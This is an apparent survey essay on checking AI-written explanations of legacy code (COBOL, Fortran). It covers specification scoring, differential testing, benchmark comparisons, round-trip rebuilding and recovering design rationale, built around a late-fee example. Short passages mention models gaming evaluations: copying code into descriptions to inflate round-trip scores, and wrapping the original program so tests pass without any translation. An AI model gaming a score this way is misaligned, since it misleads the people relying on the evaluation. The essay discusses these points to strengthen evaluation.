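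*Spec-Harness* scores preconditions and postconditions separately because a single score ranks these specifications correctly but doesn't show what to fix. It takes a real input with its correct output, uses the prover to check whether the postcondition accepts the pair, then alters the output and repeats the check. Only 35.6% of the specifications that had passed the prover accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. The measure is approximate, and matched the verdict of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications.

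Daikon also did badly. For a method that removes a number's minus sign, it typically reported that if the input was one of three observed values, the result was one of three observed outputs. This is true, but it shows how little a miner can learn from a few runs.

When coding agents received these scores as feedback, their specifications improved. OpenAI's Codex wrote good enough postconditions for 75% of one set of methods, up from 60%, and for 41% of a harder set, up from 25%. Another problem for old billing software is that the prover *Spec-Harness* uses ignores overflow and rounding, so it could not reliably check two of the most important facts about the late-fee routine.

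### Tests and checkpoints

Tests can also expose weak specifications. Faria, Trigo and colleagues removed the specifications from 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write new ones (*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, 2026). The models succeeded for 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts. Each program came with tests, but instead of running them, Dafny's prover has to deduce the expected results from the specification alone. The specification "The fee is between 0.00 and 999.99" would fail such a test, because it doesn't imply that an account with a balance of 1,000.00 pays 15.00 on day 45.

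The researchers analyzed 165 failed attempts by Claude. In seven of them, the program met its specification but the tests failed, because a postcondition was too weak or missing. The researchers found four other defects, which ordinary tests had missed, by comparing the new specifications with ones written by experts. Claude corrected all four after the researchers added tests that should fail under a correct specification. One defect was in the specification of a program that, according to its description, searches a list for a value and returns any position where it occurs. Claude's postcondition required the first such position. The code does return the first one, so the specification was true of the program but stricter than its description. A legacy system may have no description to compare with the specification, and other programs may depend on getting the first match.

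All these specifications describe a program's inputs and results. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) have models write executable checkpoints, conditions inside the code that the computer tests each time it reaches them. For a program that merges overlapping time intervals, "the intervals should be sorted before merging" is easy to read but vague. A checkpoint can require each interval to start no earlier than the previous one, which catches a program that sorted them by end time.

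Checkpoints can test claims about a program's structure that its final results can't confirm or rule out. The late-fee routine calculates a fee for an overdue account in region K and then resets it to zero. On a balance of 1,000.00, the fee at a checkpoint between the two steps would be 15.00. If the program checked the region first, the fee at the checkpoint would be zero. The final fee would be zero either way.

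Le-Anh and colleagues tested checkpoints written by a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on correct programs and on mutants. The checkpoints scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs, but only about 0.26 for rejecting mutants. After the researchers trained the model on checkpoints that had passed both tests, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.68. Qwen2.5-Coder is old, so its low starting scores are weak evidence about current models. The improvement shows that running checkpoints on correct and faulty programs is a good way to select useful ones.

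### Scaling up to legacy systems

The work on formal specifications is the furthest from legacy systems. It used short Java methods, programming-contest problems and Dafny programs averaging 23 lines. The contest problems and Dafny programs came with a description of what each program should do. Testing with mutants needs no such description, because running the old program can show which behavior to preserve. A team that can run its COBOL program could make mutants of it and check whether tests derived from an explanation distinguish them from the original.

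Miners such as Daikon have a longer record on real software, but mostly on small programs. *Perracotta* (Yang, Evans and colleagues, 2006) stated that inferring rules from runs had so far worked well only on small programs under controlled conditions. Soon afterwards, however, Ernst and colleagues reported using Daikon to help specify data structures in an air traffic control system with over a million lines of code, though they added that large programs often require the user to select part of the code or reduce the number of variables. In the 1999 experiments, running time grew roughly with the square of the number of variables, which is a problem for COBOL records with hundreds of fields.

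The 2007 version of Daikon handles C, C++, Java and Perl but not COBOL, though it also accepts tables of data in CSV format. A team could save each account's fields before and after the nightly billing run and give Daikon the resulting table, without changing the old program. The rules would cover only the run's overall effect on each account, but they would be based on real customer data and the compiler the company uses.

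## Differential testing: comparing the old program with a new one

Once an organization starts to replace the old program, developers can also use saved billing records for differential testing. They run the old and new programs on the same accounts and investigate every fee that differs.

William McKeeman described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), based on work at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Testers there generated C programs at random and gave each one to several compilers. If the results differed, or if one compiler crashed or never finished, they had probably found a bug. Nobody had to work out the right result in advance, so a computer could try far more cases than people could write by hand.

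When two compilers disagreed, the testers could check the C standard to see which was wrong. A team replacing a legacy system usually has no such document, so it uses the old program as the oracle. OpenAI notes that a migration has to preserve the behavior the system depends on, and the old program is the best record of that behavior, although it also contains every old mistake.

Suppose that developers translate the late-fee routine into Java. Their version rounds to the nearest cent, and its fee field has room for large and negative amounts. For four accounts outside region K, the comparison looks like this:

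| Days overdue | Balance | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 1,234.56 | 18.51 | 18.52 |
| 45 | 70,000.00 | 50.00 | 1,050.00 |
| 45 | −200.00 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

The extra cent in the second row is a translation error, and the developers will probably correct it. In the third row, the bug is in the old program. Neither result in the last row is obviously right, since the old program charges a customer the company owes money to, and the new one pays that customer for being late. Differential testing finds these accounts, but somebody who knows the business has to decide what to do about them.

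### Where the inputs come from

If the old program has no tests, developers can start by writing some that record what it does. Michael Feathers called these characterization tests in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004). A programmer writes a test with an expected result that is almost certainly wrong, runs it, and replaces the expected result with the program's actual output. For the balance of 70,000.00, the finished test would require a fee of 50.00, whether or not that fee is correct. Because the test is meant to detect changes in behavior, it can copy its expected result from the program, which would ruin a test of an explanation.

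Developers can also replay production records by feeding a real day's or month's inputs to both programs. Both programs have to start from identical copies of the database and use the original date. If they use the current date instead, an account that was 30 days overdue in March will appear much more overdue in the replay. The comparison should also skip fields that differ for harmless reasons, such as the time a program wrote a record.

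In parallel running, both programs process live work for weeks or months, while the business uses only the old program's results. The new program needs its own copy of the database so that it can't charge anyone twice. Parallel running can catch problems that saved records wouldn't contain, such as a file that arrives late. But it is expensive, because staff have to operate two systems and investigate differences every day. It also covers only what happens in that period, so a trial from February to May will not include the end of the year.

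### How much an error-free run proves

Suppose that a team replays 100,000 records and finds no mismatch. If the two programs differ on a share *p* of all records, and the team chose *n* records at random, the chance that it sees no mismatch is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the programs differ on a fraction *p* of records, the chance of finding no differences in *n* randomly chosen records falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A team that tests 100,000 records and finds no differences can therefore be 95% confident that the programs differ on fewer than 3 records in 100,000. A company that bills ten million accounts a month could still charge up to 300 of them a different fee than the old program would have.

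The overflow shows how easily a replay can miss a rare condition. If one record in a million has a balance large enough to overflow the late fee, the chance that 100,000 records include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The team would need about three million records to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The mismatch rate also doesn't measure the size of each error, so a difference of one cent counts the same as a difference of 1,000.00.

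These figures apply only to records like the ones in the sample. Replaying a week in March provides no such guarantee about December or a new kind of account. A large sample can also provide less evidence than its size suggests. If a team replays the same million accounts on 30 consecutive nights, it hasn't tested 30 million independent records, because most of those accounts hardly change from one night to the next.

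If the team finds a mismatch, corrects the program and runs the same records again, a clean result no longer supports the 3/*n* bound. The developers, or an AI agent working for them, may have fitted the program to those records. The team needs fresh records for the final count.

### Searching for difficult inputs

A single test account with a balance of 70,000.00 would reveal the overflow with less computation than three million random records. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically searches for useful inputs while a model translates COBOL into C. The system uses symbolic execution to find inputs that lead down different paths through the program.

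The system first uses the GnuCOBOL compiler to turn each program into C, because its developers knew of no open-source symbolic execution tool that generates tests directly from COBOL. The C behaves like the original but is very hard to read. One short program became 283 lines, when a person would have needed about 20. KLEE, a symbolic execution tool, then finds inputs that follow different paths through the program, and a model suggests more inputs after reading the COBOL. The system runs the original program on all of these inputs and saves the outputs as the expected results. If the model's translation gives a different output, the model receives the failing case and tries to repair the code.

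The late-fee routine has two conditions, so it has four paths. Four accounts with balances of 1,000.00 could cover them all without revealing the overflow or the dropped fractions of a cent. A symbolic execution tool would look for a larger balance only if it treated the compiler's handling of an oversized result as another branch.

The experiment also suggests that the usefulness of tests depends on more than how much code they cover. With GPT-4o-mini, the model's own tests reached 52% of branches and KLEE's reached 47%. But after repairs guided only by KLEE's tests, the translations gave the right output on an average of 66% of the final test inputs, compared with 55% after repairs guided only by the model's tests. Entin and colleagues attribute the difference to the extreme values and malformed data that symbolic execution tends to produce. A model's tests tend to use ordinary inputs such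 as "hello".

When a comparison fails, delta debugging helps find the cause by shrinking the input while the failure persists. Suppose two programs disagree on the total fees for a batch of 1,024 accounts because one fee overflows. If the accounts don't affect each other, the tool can repeatedly split the batch in half and keep the half that still produces a mismatch. After ten rounds, one account remains. The tool can then simplify that account's values, for instance by reducing its balance to 66,666.67, the smallest that still produces the mismatch. A programmer who sees that balance next to a fee of 0.00 has a good chance of finding the cause.

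In *SEDCoT*, delta debugging shrank many inputs to nothing or to a single character. These inputs usually revealed a difference in how the programs initialized their variables. For example, a COBOL program that prints "foo" when two entries match also prints it when the user enters nothing, because GnuCOBOL gives both variables the same starting value. With GPT-4o-mini, an average of 72% of outputs were correct for the full system, 59% without delta debugging, and 39% when the model translated unaided.

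However, shrinking an input can hide a second bug. If "abc" and "ab" make a program crash for different reasons, the tool may reduce the first to the second, and the repair will then address only one of the bugs. Entin and colleagues therefore let the model first try to repair the program using the full inputs.

None of the translations passed all 500 final tests for its program, although half of the 319 programs had 32 lines or fewer. This is weak evidence about migrations today, because the models are old and many inputs contained unprintable characters that a billing file would rarely include. The comparison between kinds of test will probably stay valid for longer.

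### Checking intermediate values

If a team compares only final outputs, two errors may cancel each other out, and a mismatch in a long program may be hard to trace. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues at IBM, 2025) describes the dilemma. Testing each COBOL paragraph separately means building an environment for each one. A test of the whole program is likely to fail, because if ten paragraphs each have a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 35%. The team then has to find the faulty paragraph.

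Comparing values at selected points inside the programs is a compromise. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, published in September 2026, describes how the French AI company did this when it moved a European energy operator's underground reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++. The original program had 40,000 lines of code and no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and comments.

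Before starting the translation, Mistral built what it calls a parity harness, software for checking that the Fortran and C++ versions agree. Mistral added routines to the Fortran program that write the program's state to a file at chosen points. A test framework loads these snapshots into the C++ version and compares the numbers. The tests cover the final results and some intermediate values that the operator's engineers considered critical. In one example, the Fortran program calculated a gas density of 42.71834, which became the reference value for the C++ module.

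Snapshots let a team test one module before finishing the others. The new module can start from the old program's numbers, so mistakes elsewhere in the new program don't affect the test.

Mistral also published a short piece of Fortran with its C++ counterpart, as a simplified illustration of how much the structure changes. The Fortran routine estimates the gas density in each reservoir cell from a table, using the same row for every cell. The C++ function looks up a row for the pressure it receives. If the cells' pressures belong to different rows, the two pieces of code as printed will give different densities. Someone comparing them by eye could easily miss this, but a test of the densities in a reservoir with varied pressures would reveal it.

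Mistral defined agreement as numerical equality. Some scientific programs need a small tolerance, because adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The team then has to decide how much difference is harmless. In billing, a tolerance of even one cent would hide the rounding error in the Java version of the late-fee routine.

Intermediate values can also differ when nothing is wrong. For example, they would differ if the new late-fee routine checked the region before calculating a fee. As developers reorganize more of the code, the two programs have fewer points in common where these values can be compared.

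### Why two benchmarks disagree

Two evaluations from October 2026 used hidden tests to measure how well models migrate software, and their results look incompatible. In OpenAI's evaluation, models migrate COBOL programs to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026) quotes the company's rules, which require the new program's visible output to match the old one's byte for byte. A migration succeeds only if it passes every test. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 97.9% of cases, but it scored 65.1% in Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026).

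| | OpenAI | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | COBOL | 30 open-source command-line programs in modern languages, and 10 COBOL programs |
| Score | Share of migrations that pass every test | Average share of tests passed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.9%, or 86.6% with little reasoning | 65.1% |
| Best score | 97.9% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 69.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |

OpenAI's stricter scoring makes the gap more puzzling. A migration that passes 199 of 200 tests scores 99.5% under Vals AI's rules and zero under OpenAI's. The gap must come mostly from differences in the programs and their tests.

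Three-quarters of Vals AI's score comes from the modern programs. Models must migrate each one to four other languages, with roughly 100 to 400 tests per migration. Vals AI reports that only Claude Fable 5 passed every test on any of the 120 migrations, and it did so on six. GPT-6 Astra completed none but passed at least half of the tests on 89, compared with 73 for Fable 5. Which model looks better depends on whether a partly correct program is useful to the user.

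The remaining quarter is COBOL. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 63.5% on the modern programs, so its COBOL score must have been about 4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5 = 70.0%. The same calculation gives almost exactly 70% for more than twenty of the 79 models, including some that did much worse on the modern programs, and no model scores noticeably higher. With ten COBOL programs, the simplest explanation is that all these models passed every test on seven programs and none on the other three. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to get the same score unless the tests or the setup had a problem. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests.

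If that explanation is right, the two evaluations may not disagree much about COBOL. In both, a migrated program can still pass every hidden test and differ from the original on an input that no test contains. OpenAI's rules also reward copying every bug. A model that corrected the late-fee overflow would fail if one test had a large enough balance. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a company might prefer the corrected program.

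### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A proof could cover every input. Suppose the developers correct the rounding and the sign in their Java version but keep the larger fee field. A tool can turn the old and new fee calculations into formulas, using IBM's overflow rule for the old one. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, can then look for a balance on which the fees differ. It might return 66,666.67. If the developers also limit the new fee to three digits before the decimal point, the solver can prove that the two fees are equal for all of the roughly two billion balances that fit in the balance field.

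No procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent for every pair of programs. For example, one program might print 0 and stop, while another runs some program *X* with its output hidden, then prints 0 and stops. The two are equivalent only if *X* eventually stops. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

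Turing's result doesn't rule out proofs for particular programs, and business software contains many simple calculations like the late fee. In practice, loops, databases and calls to other software make proofs difficult. The tool also needs an accurate model of the compiler's behavior. A prover that ignores overflow, such as the one behind *Spec-Harness*, could produce a false proof that the old fee and the uncorrected new fee are always equal.

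Froimovich and colleagues acknowledge that tools such as KLEE can check equivalence in specific cases. But they consider proofs of equivalence impractical for translating COBOL into Java because the two languages work so differently. IBM instead combines automatic checks of the code, tests that run it, and model judges.

### From a matching program to a true explanation

If a new program matches the old one on millions of records, the match supports the AI-written explanation that came with it only if a mistake in the explanation would have caused a mistake in the new program. When a model translates directly from the old code, a mistake in the explanation often has no effect on the new program.

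For example, a model could correctly translate the late-fee condition into Java as `daysLate > 30` but write the comment "Accounts 30 or more days overdue pay a fee" above it. Comments don't affect how the program runs, so both the old and new programs charge nothing on day 30. Every test would pass, and the programs could even be proved equivalent, but the comment would still be false.

Mistral's project checked the code and the documentation differently. The harness compared the programs' numerical output. More than a hundred agents wrote the documentation by describing the Fortran code, starting with routines that call no others and working upward, and they could also consult the old PDFs. A reviewer agent regularly looked for new descriptions and ordered corrections where it thought them necessary. If an agent copied an outdated statement from a PDF and the reviewer missed it, the C++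 program could still produce the right densities. The published account gives no error rate for the documentation, so passing the numerical tests shouldn't be taken as evidence that the documentation is accurate.

A correct translation is some evidence that the model understood the program and that its explanation is also right, especially if the model has restructured the code. But a model can also translate one statement at a time with little grasp of what the statements do together. In Mistral's first attempt, agents worked for a week without supervision and produced a working program that kept the old global data and jumps, like Fortran written in C++. Vals AI gives zero to any submission that simply wraps the original program, because a wrapper would pass the tests without translating anything.

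Vals AI also rates the new code's readability and documentation separately from its tests, and found that the programs that pass the most tests don't always get the best ratings. The ratings don't show whether the documentation is true, but this result is another reason not to treat a high test score as a sign of overall quality.

Comparing the records from differential testing with the sentences of an explanation can still help to check it directly. For example, the mismatch between 50.00 and 1,050.00 points to an overflow that the explanation doesn't mention. A match between the programs is evidence about the explanation only if developers built the new program from it without seeing the old code.

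## Rebuilding the program from its explanation

In a round trip, one model explains a program, and a second model that has never seen the code rebuilds the program from the explanation. A computer then runs the original and rebuilt programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, as in differential testing, but here a mismatch can show that the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Rebuilding a program from its explanation mainly tests whether the explanation is complete. Unlike someone who writes tests from the explanation's sentences, a rebuilder has to decide what the program does in every case, including those the explanation doesn't mention. Some of these decisions will probably differ from what the original program does.

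Suppose that a model rebuilds the late-fee routine from the flawed AI text. It does this once in COBOL, using the original data declarations, and once in Java, with a fee field that can hold any amount:

| Days overdue | Balance | Original | Rebuilt in COBOL | Rebuilt in Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000.00 | 0.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 45 | 1,234.56 | 18.51 | 18.52 | 18.52 |
| 45 | 70,000.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 1,050.00 |
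| 45 | −200.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

The first two mismatches trace back to the false statements, "30 or more" and "rounded to the nearest cent". The last two rows concern behavior the text omits, and there only the Java version differs from the original. The COBOL version has the same small, unsigned fee field as the original, so with IBM's compiler it reproduces both oddities by accident. Like the earlier tests, a round trip can't check the clause about state law.

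### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned this idea into a measure. They wanted to grade models rather than explanations, without paying people to write test problems. A model describes a piece of code, the researchers replace the code with the description, and the same model writes the missing code. If *x* is the original code and *x̂* a rebuilt version, sim(*x̂*, *x*) is 1 if the rebuilt version passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Then

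RTC(*x*) = average of sim(*x̂*, *x*) over all descriptions and rebuilds

They used three descriptions of each piece and one rebuild from each, so a piece with one successful rebuild scored 1/3.

For seven models and a standard set of small Python problems, the scores correlated at 0.96 with the models' usual results, which rely on human-written descriptions. This suggests that the measure ranks models sensibly, but it is weaker evidence about any single description. In one example, the original code only looked at the oldest item in a list, while the description said to "discard the oldest element". The rebuilt code removed the item but still passed, because the surrounding program would have dropped it anyway.

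The result also depends on the tests. When Allamanis and colleagues moved on to real open-source projects, they had to discard about 40% of the code they sampled. Deleting that code didn't change any test result, so even a blank description of it could have earned a perfect score.

### Larger programs and what gets lost

In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) rebuilt whole files from SymPy, a Python algebra library. The rebuilder received a description of the file, the surrounding project, and a list of the names that other files expect to find in it. On 11 files of 48 to 2,470 lines, the rebuilt versions passed an average of 32% of the tests. One file passed every test on all three attempts, and four failed every test on all three. Some descriptions left out the exact wording of an output, or a rule that an object must never change.

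The researchers also tried three texts from OpenWiki, a tool that documents code for AI agents. These scored 0, 0.67 and 0, compared with 0.73, 1.00 and 0.85 for the researchers' own descriptions. OpenWiki's documentation was clear, but it omitted internal details needed to rebuild the file, such as a helper function that the tests use. It might still be enough for someone who only wants to use the library.

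In *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, Grynets, Piznak and colleagues at EPAM (2026) turn the round trip into a migration method. A model first turns the old code into a neutral specification in ordinary language, then writes the new code from it. They argue that direct translation hides how the model understood the program, while people can review and correct a written specification.

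To measure what is lost, they map which parts of each program depend on which others, and compare the two maps:

α = 1 − (old links missing from the new program) / (all old links)

β = 1 − (new links with no counterpart in the old program) / (all new links)

A third score measures how well the inputs and outputs are preserved. The total is a weighted average of that score and the harmonic mean of α and β. The paper reports no measured values for any of them.

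The late-fee routine has three links, because the fee depends on the balance, the days overdue and the region. If the explanation left out region K, the rebuilt routine would lack the region link and α would fall to 2/3. But the routine rebuilt from the flawed AI explanation has the same links as the original, so α and β are both 1, even though it wrongly charges customers on day 30. These scores can detect a lost dependency but not a wrong number. Grynets and colleagues list behavioral tests as a separate measure.

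### When the explanation contains the code

A model can pass a round-trip test by restating the program line by line: "Set the fee to zero. If the days late are greater than 30, compute the fee as the balance times 0.015." A rebuilder could reproduce the routine from this, but a reader learns little that the code doesn't already show.

A transcript like this can also hide a false statement. If an explanation begins with a false rule, such as "Accounts 30 or more days overdue pay a late fee", and then restates the code correctly, the rebuilder may follow the restatement and produce a program that matches the original.

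Allamanis and colleagues warned that a model trained on round-trip scores might learn to repeat the code in its descriptions. They limited descriptions to 128 characters, which is enough for the main late-fee rule but not for both the rule and the overflow. A limit that scales with the length of the code makes more sense for a system with many exceptions. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) reports the best results when a description could have as many lines as the function it described, and no improvement when it could have two or three times as many.

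Choosing explanations by their round-trip scores still makes them more like code. The only SymPy file that Arman and Molybog rebuilt perfectly every time had a description 1.57 times as long as the code, measured in tokens. They then had a model improve the instructions for writing descriptions, with a small penalty for length. Under the winning instructions, a description had to include every import, the exact value of every constant and the exact conditions for every error. On two files that the model had not used to improve the instructions, the average score rose from 0.5 to 1.0.

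A filter can reject the most obvious copying. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) has models turn mathematical expressions into word problems and back, and uses fixed rules to reject any problem that contains mathematical notation. A filter for symbols would miss much of the code copied from a COBOL program, because COBOL reads somewhat like English. The filter would have to look for field names, or for statements in the same order as the code.

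*SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) detects code-like texts by having three models each rebuild a function three times from the text. The models must follow any implementation details in the text but can otherwise write the function as they like. If the nine versions are very similar, the text probably dictated how to write them. This works better for longer programs, since even a good description of a routine as short as the late-fee one would lead to nine similar versions.

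### When the rebuilder fills the gaps

Suppose somebody deletes "rounded to the nearest cent" from the AI text. A rebuilder that writes the simplest COBOL won't specify rounding, so its program will produce 18.51, like the original. The match hides that the text no longer covers fractions of a cent.

Rebuilding the program in another language removes some of these coincidences, as the Java version did for the overflow. Using several rebuilders also helps, because if one rounds and another doesn't, the explanation is unclear about rounding. But if each of three rebuilders has an independent 70% chance of dropping the fractions, all three will drop them 34% of the time, and shared habits would make this more likely.

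A rebuilder may also have memorized the program from its training data. This is a serious concern for popular open-source libraries, but less so for a bank's private COBOL code.

The most useful control is to rebuild the program from its name and interface alone, to see how much the explanation adds. Allamanis and colleagues call the difference in scores "lift" and calculate it by replacing the description with "TODO: Implement." On the small Python problems, Gemini Pro's round-trip score was 34.8% and its lift was 19.6 points, so it would have scored 15.2% without a description. The weakest model, PaLM 2-S, had a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions made almost no difference.

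Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) show in *The Code of Theseus* that a score can mislead without such a comparison. They had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries from documents that a model wrote using each project's dependency map and files such as the README. The agent also received the interface and 30% of the tests. The rebuilt libraries passed 35.8% of the remaining tests when the agent had a statement of purpose, requirements and a description of the architecture, and 33.7% when it had only the statement of purpose. That difference could easily be due to chance.

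The extra documents did help the agent divide the code into modules as the original programmers had. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match rose from 0.54 to 0.63 for modules that the interface hadn't already named. The experiment may also have missed improvements in the program's behavior, because 69% of the runs used up their budget of steps.

*Remember Your Trace* (2026) compares layers of documentation by removing the bodies of 312 functions and having a model rebuild each one from its own description, then with the module's description added, and then with the whole project's. A team could test a single sentence the same way, by having a model rebuild the code with and without it. If the rebuilt late-fee routine exempts region K only when the text includes the sentence about region K, the model got the rule from that sentence.

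### When the rebuilder misreads the text

A mismatch can also be the rebuilder's fault. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations are correct and complete, and that the rebuilder reproduces the program from 90% of these and from 10% of the flawed ones. Of the 26 mismatches, 8 will come from good explanations.

The test can be useless if the model rebuilding the program is too weak. Two open-weight models that Arman and Molybog tried scored zero on every file because they imported things that didn't exist. Even with the stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a single syntax error or bad import in a large file could stop every test from running. Arman and Molybog also found that the longer a file's description was relative to its code, the more faithfully the file was rebuilt (a correlation of 0.88). They concluded that the relatively short descriptions were too compressed. But the relatively long descriptions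 mostly belonged to short files, which are probably easier to rebuild from any text.

Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of model that rebuilds the program matters. When Dristi and Dwyer replaced theirs with two other models, correctness scores changed by an average of only 0.04 to 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. But when Eghbali and colleagues gave two other models descriptions refined with GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano wrote working code from 89.6% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from only 74.7%. Both studies used Python functions. Models are trained on much less COBOL, so rebuilding a COBOL program in a more common language may avoid some errors unrelated to the explanation.

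A team can estimate its rebuilder's error rate by giving it explanations that specialists have already verified. The team should also keep separate counts of rebuilt programs that don't compile and those that run but give different results from the original.

For each remaining mismatch, someone can compare the explanation with the original program's output. If the explanation rules out that output, as it does on day 30, the explanation is false. If it allows both programs' outputs, it is incomplete. If it allows only the original's output, the rebuilder misread it.

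### The dispute over circularity

Nikita and Thiyagarajan ban this method from their COBOL benchmark, calling it "circular validation". They argue that it tests whether one model can interpret another's output, rather than whether the documentation describes the original code.

Dristi and Dwyer argue that running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Their software generates inputs, runs the original and rebuilt programs, and counts how often the outputs are identical. They tested this on 84 pairs of summaries, where each pair described the same function. Dristi and Dwyer themselves had agreed on which summary in each pair was more correct, although they chose without seeing the scores. The round-trip score favored the same summary in 96% of the pairs, compared with 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60% for Claude Opus 4.8 as judges.

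The circularity objection is much stronger when a model also decides whether the programs match. The tool by Eghbali and colleagues keeps revising a description until the model that rebuilt the code judges the new code equivalent to the original. The revisions helped, since 53.4% of the final descriptions led to code that passed the tests, compared with 34.0% of descriptions written in one attempt. But tests confirmed only 66.4% of the model's verdicts of equivalence, though another passage in the paper gives 88.9%.

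Running the programs doesn't fully answer the objection, because a person may misread an explanation that a model interprets correctly. Eghbali and colleagues define equivalence relative to a particular model. If an explanation says that fees apply "from 30 days", two models might both take this to mean more than 30, and the rebuilt program would match the original. A developer could reasonably take it to include day 30. A team whose developers will work from the explanations could have a few programmers rebuild a sample of routines by hand, to see whether they make mistakes that the models don't.

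## Purposes and reasons the code does not record

Developers could rebuild the late-fee routine perfectly from an explanation that gives the wrong reason for exempting region K. The reason still matters because they will keep the exemption if they believe a law requires it, but may remove it if they think it is left over from an old promotion.

### Why tests cannot settle a purpose

The argument that tests can't settle claims about intent has two premises: a test's result depends only on how the program behaves, and two programs written for different purposes can behave identically. If both are true, two such programs pass and fail the same tests, so no number of tests can show which purpose either one had.

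Suppose two companies use identical copies of the late-fee routine. One exempted region K because of a law, and the other did it to win customers from a competitor there. A test is equally likely to pass under either reason, so in the odds formula for combining test results, each pass multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves them unchanged. Checking the code's structure doesn't help either, because both companies have the same code.

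The second premise holds for only some pairs of purposes. A three-month promotion would normally have an end date, so the lack of one in the routine makes a promotion somewhat less likely. But a poor fit between code and purpose doesn't rule the purpose out, since programmers make mistakes. If the law protects only households and the routine also exempts businesses, the law may not have been the reason, or a programmer may have implemented it carelessly.

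### What names and change records add

Names, comments, old test data and the history of changes can all be evidence of purpose, but tests still can't check claims about it. If someone renames `REGION` to `X1`, the program runs exactly as before, so only a reader can use the evidence in the name.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models rely on names. The researchers replaced the names in Python programs without changing what the programs did, then asked four models for summaries. GPT-4o's average score for summaries of whole classes (bundles of related code) fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. It recognized one program as the game Minesweeper when the original names were present, but described changes to a grid line by line when they were replaced. On solutions to programming contests, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, because standard algorithms,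 unlike an exemption in a billing program, are recognizable from their structure.

The models are old and GPT-4o also graded the summaries, so the exact scores matter little. The dependence on names is a concern for legacy software, where names may be uninformative or out of date. A field called `LAW-EXEMPT` would be good evidence that a programmer once thought a law applied, but it wouldn't show that the programmer was right or that nobody later used the field for something else.

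A model can also get a rule backwards. *Semantic Reverse Engineering Legacy Software Applications with ChatGPT, Gemini AI, and Claude* (2026) describes old code that helps to enforce a rule in a database of rulers that no two people may rule a country at the same time unless, for example, they were married or were parent and child. The model inferred that two people who ruled a country together could not be married, unless one was the other's parent. A careful reader might notice how odd this is, but would have no such clue that a legal reason given for region K was false.

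Change records are more promising. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, studied 63 changes to five open-source Java projects by reading the programmers' notes on each change, the comments in the code, and the related bug reports and discussions. They found the goal (what the programmer wanted to achieve) for 61 changes, but the need (why anyone wanted it) for only 34. In the late-fee example, "exempt region K" is the goal and the law would be the need. They also found rejected alternatives for nine changes and constraints for none.

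The need for a change was often explained somewhere other than the programmer's own note about it. One note recorded that a project was dropping support for a networking feature, but the reason, a fault in Android that could crash programs, was in a code comment and two bug reports. Sun and colleagues built a tool to search for such passages. It found 93% of the relevant sentences, but only about half of the sentences it selected were relevant. No tool can find a reason that nobody wrote down, and a COBOL program from the 1970s probably has far fewer written records than these projects, whose developers discuss their work in public.

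### Evidence about region K

To investigate the legal reason, a team first needs the date of the change. If the change log is missing, old billing records may show the last month in which a customer in region K paid a late fee. The team can then look for evidence like this:

| Evidence | Would support the legal reason | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The statute as it stood on that date | It banned late fees on these accounts | It took effect years later |
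| The change request | It cites the statute | It asks for a trial of fee-free billing |
| Contracts | A regional contract refers to the ban | The company promised a local partner that customers would pay no fees |
| Correspondence | A lawyer told the billing department to stop charging | The marketing department asked for the exemption |
| Former staff | Two people separately remember the lawyer's instruction | The programmer remembers a pilot project |

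A dated change request that cites the statute is much stronger evidence than the statute alone, because it connects the law to the code. The team can also check whether customers in other regions with the same ban still paid late fees. If they did, the legal reason becomes less likely. Former staff should give their account before they see the AI explanation, because a plausible explanation may influence what they remember.

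For a rewrite, whether the company may charge late fees now is often a more urgent question than why the exemption was introduced. The company's lawyers can answer it without knowing the original reason, which may no longer be why the exemption exists. The exemption could have begun as a promotion and become compulsory when a law passed ten years later. But lawyers who look only for a statute could miss a promise in an old contract, and knowing the original reason tells them where else to look.

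### Bugs, rules and workarounds

Developers also need to know whether anyone wants an odd behavior to continue. The same code could reflect a rule the organization wants, a bug nobody intended, or a workaround for some limitation of the system. Other people or programs may come to depend on a workaround.

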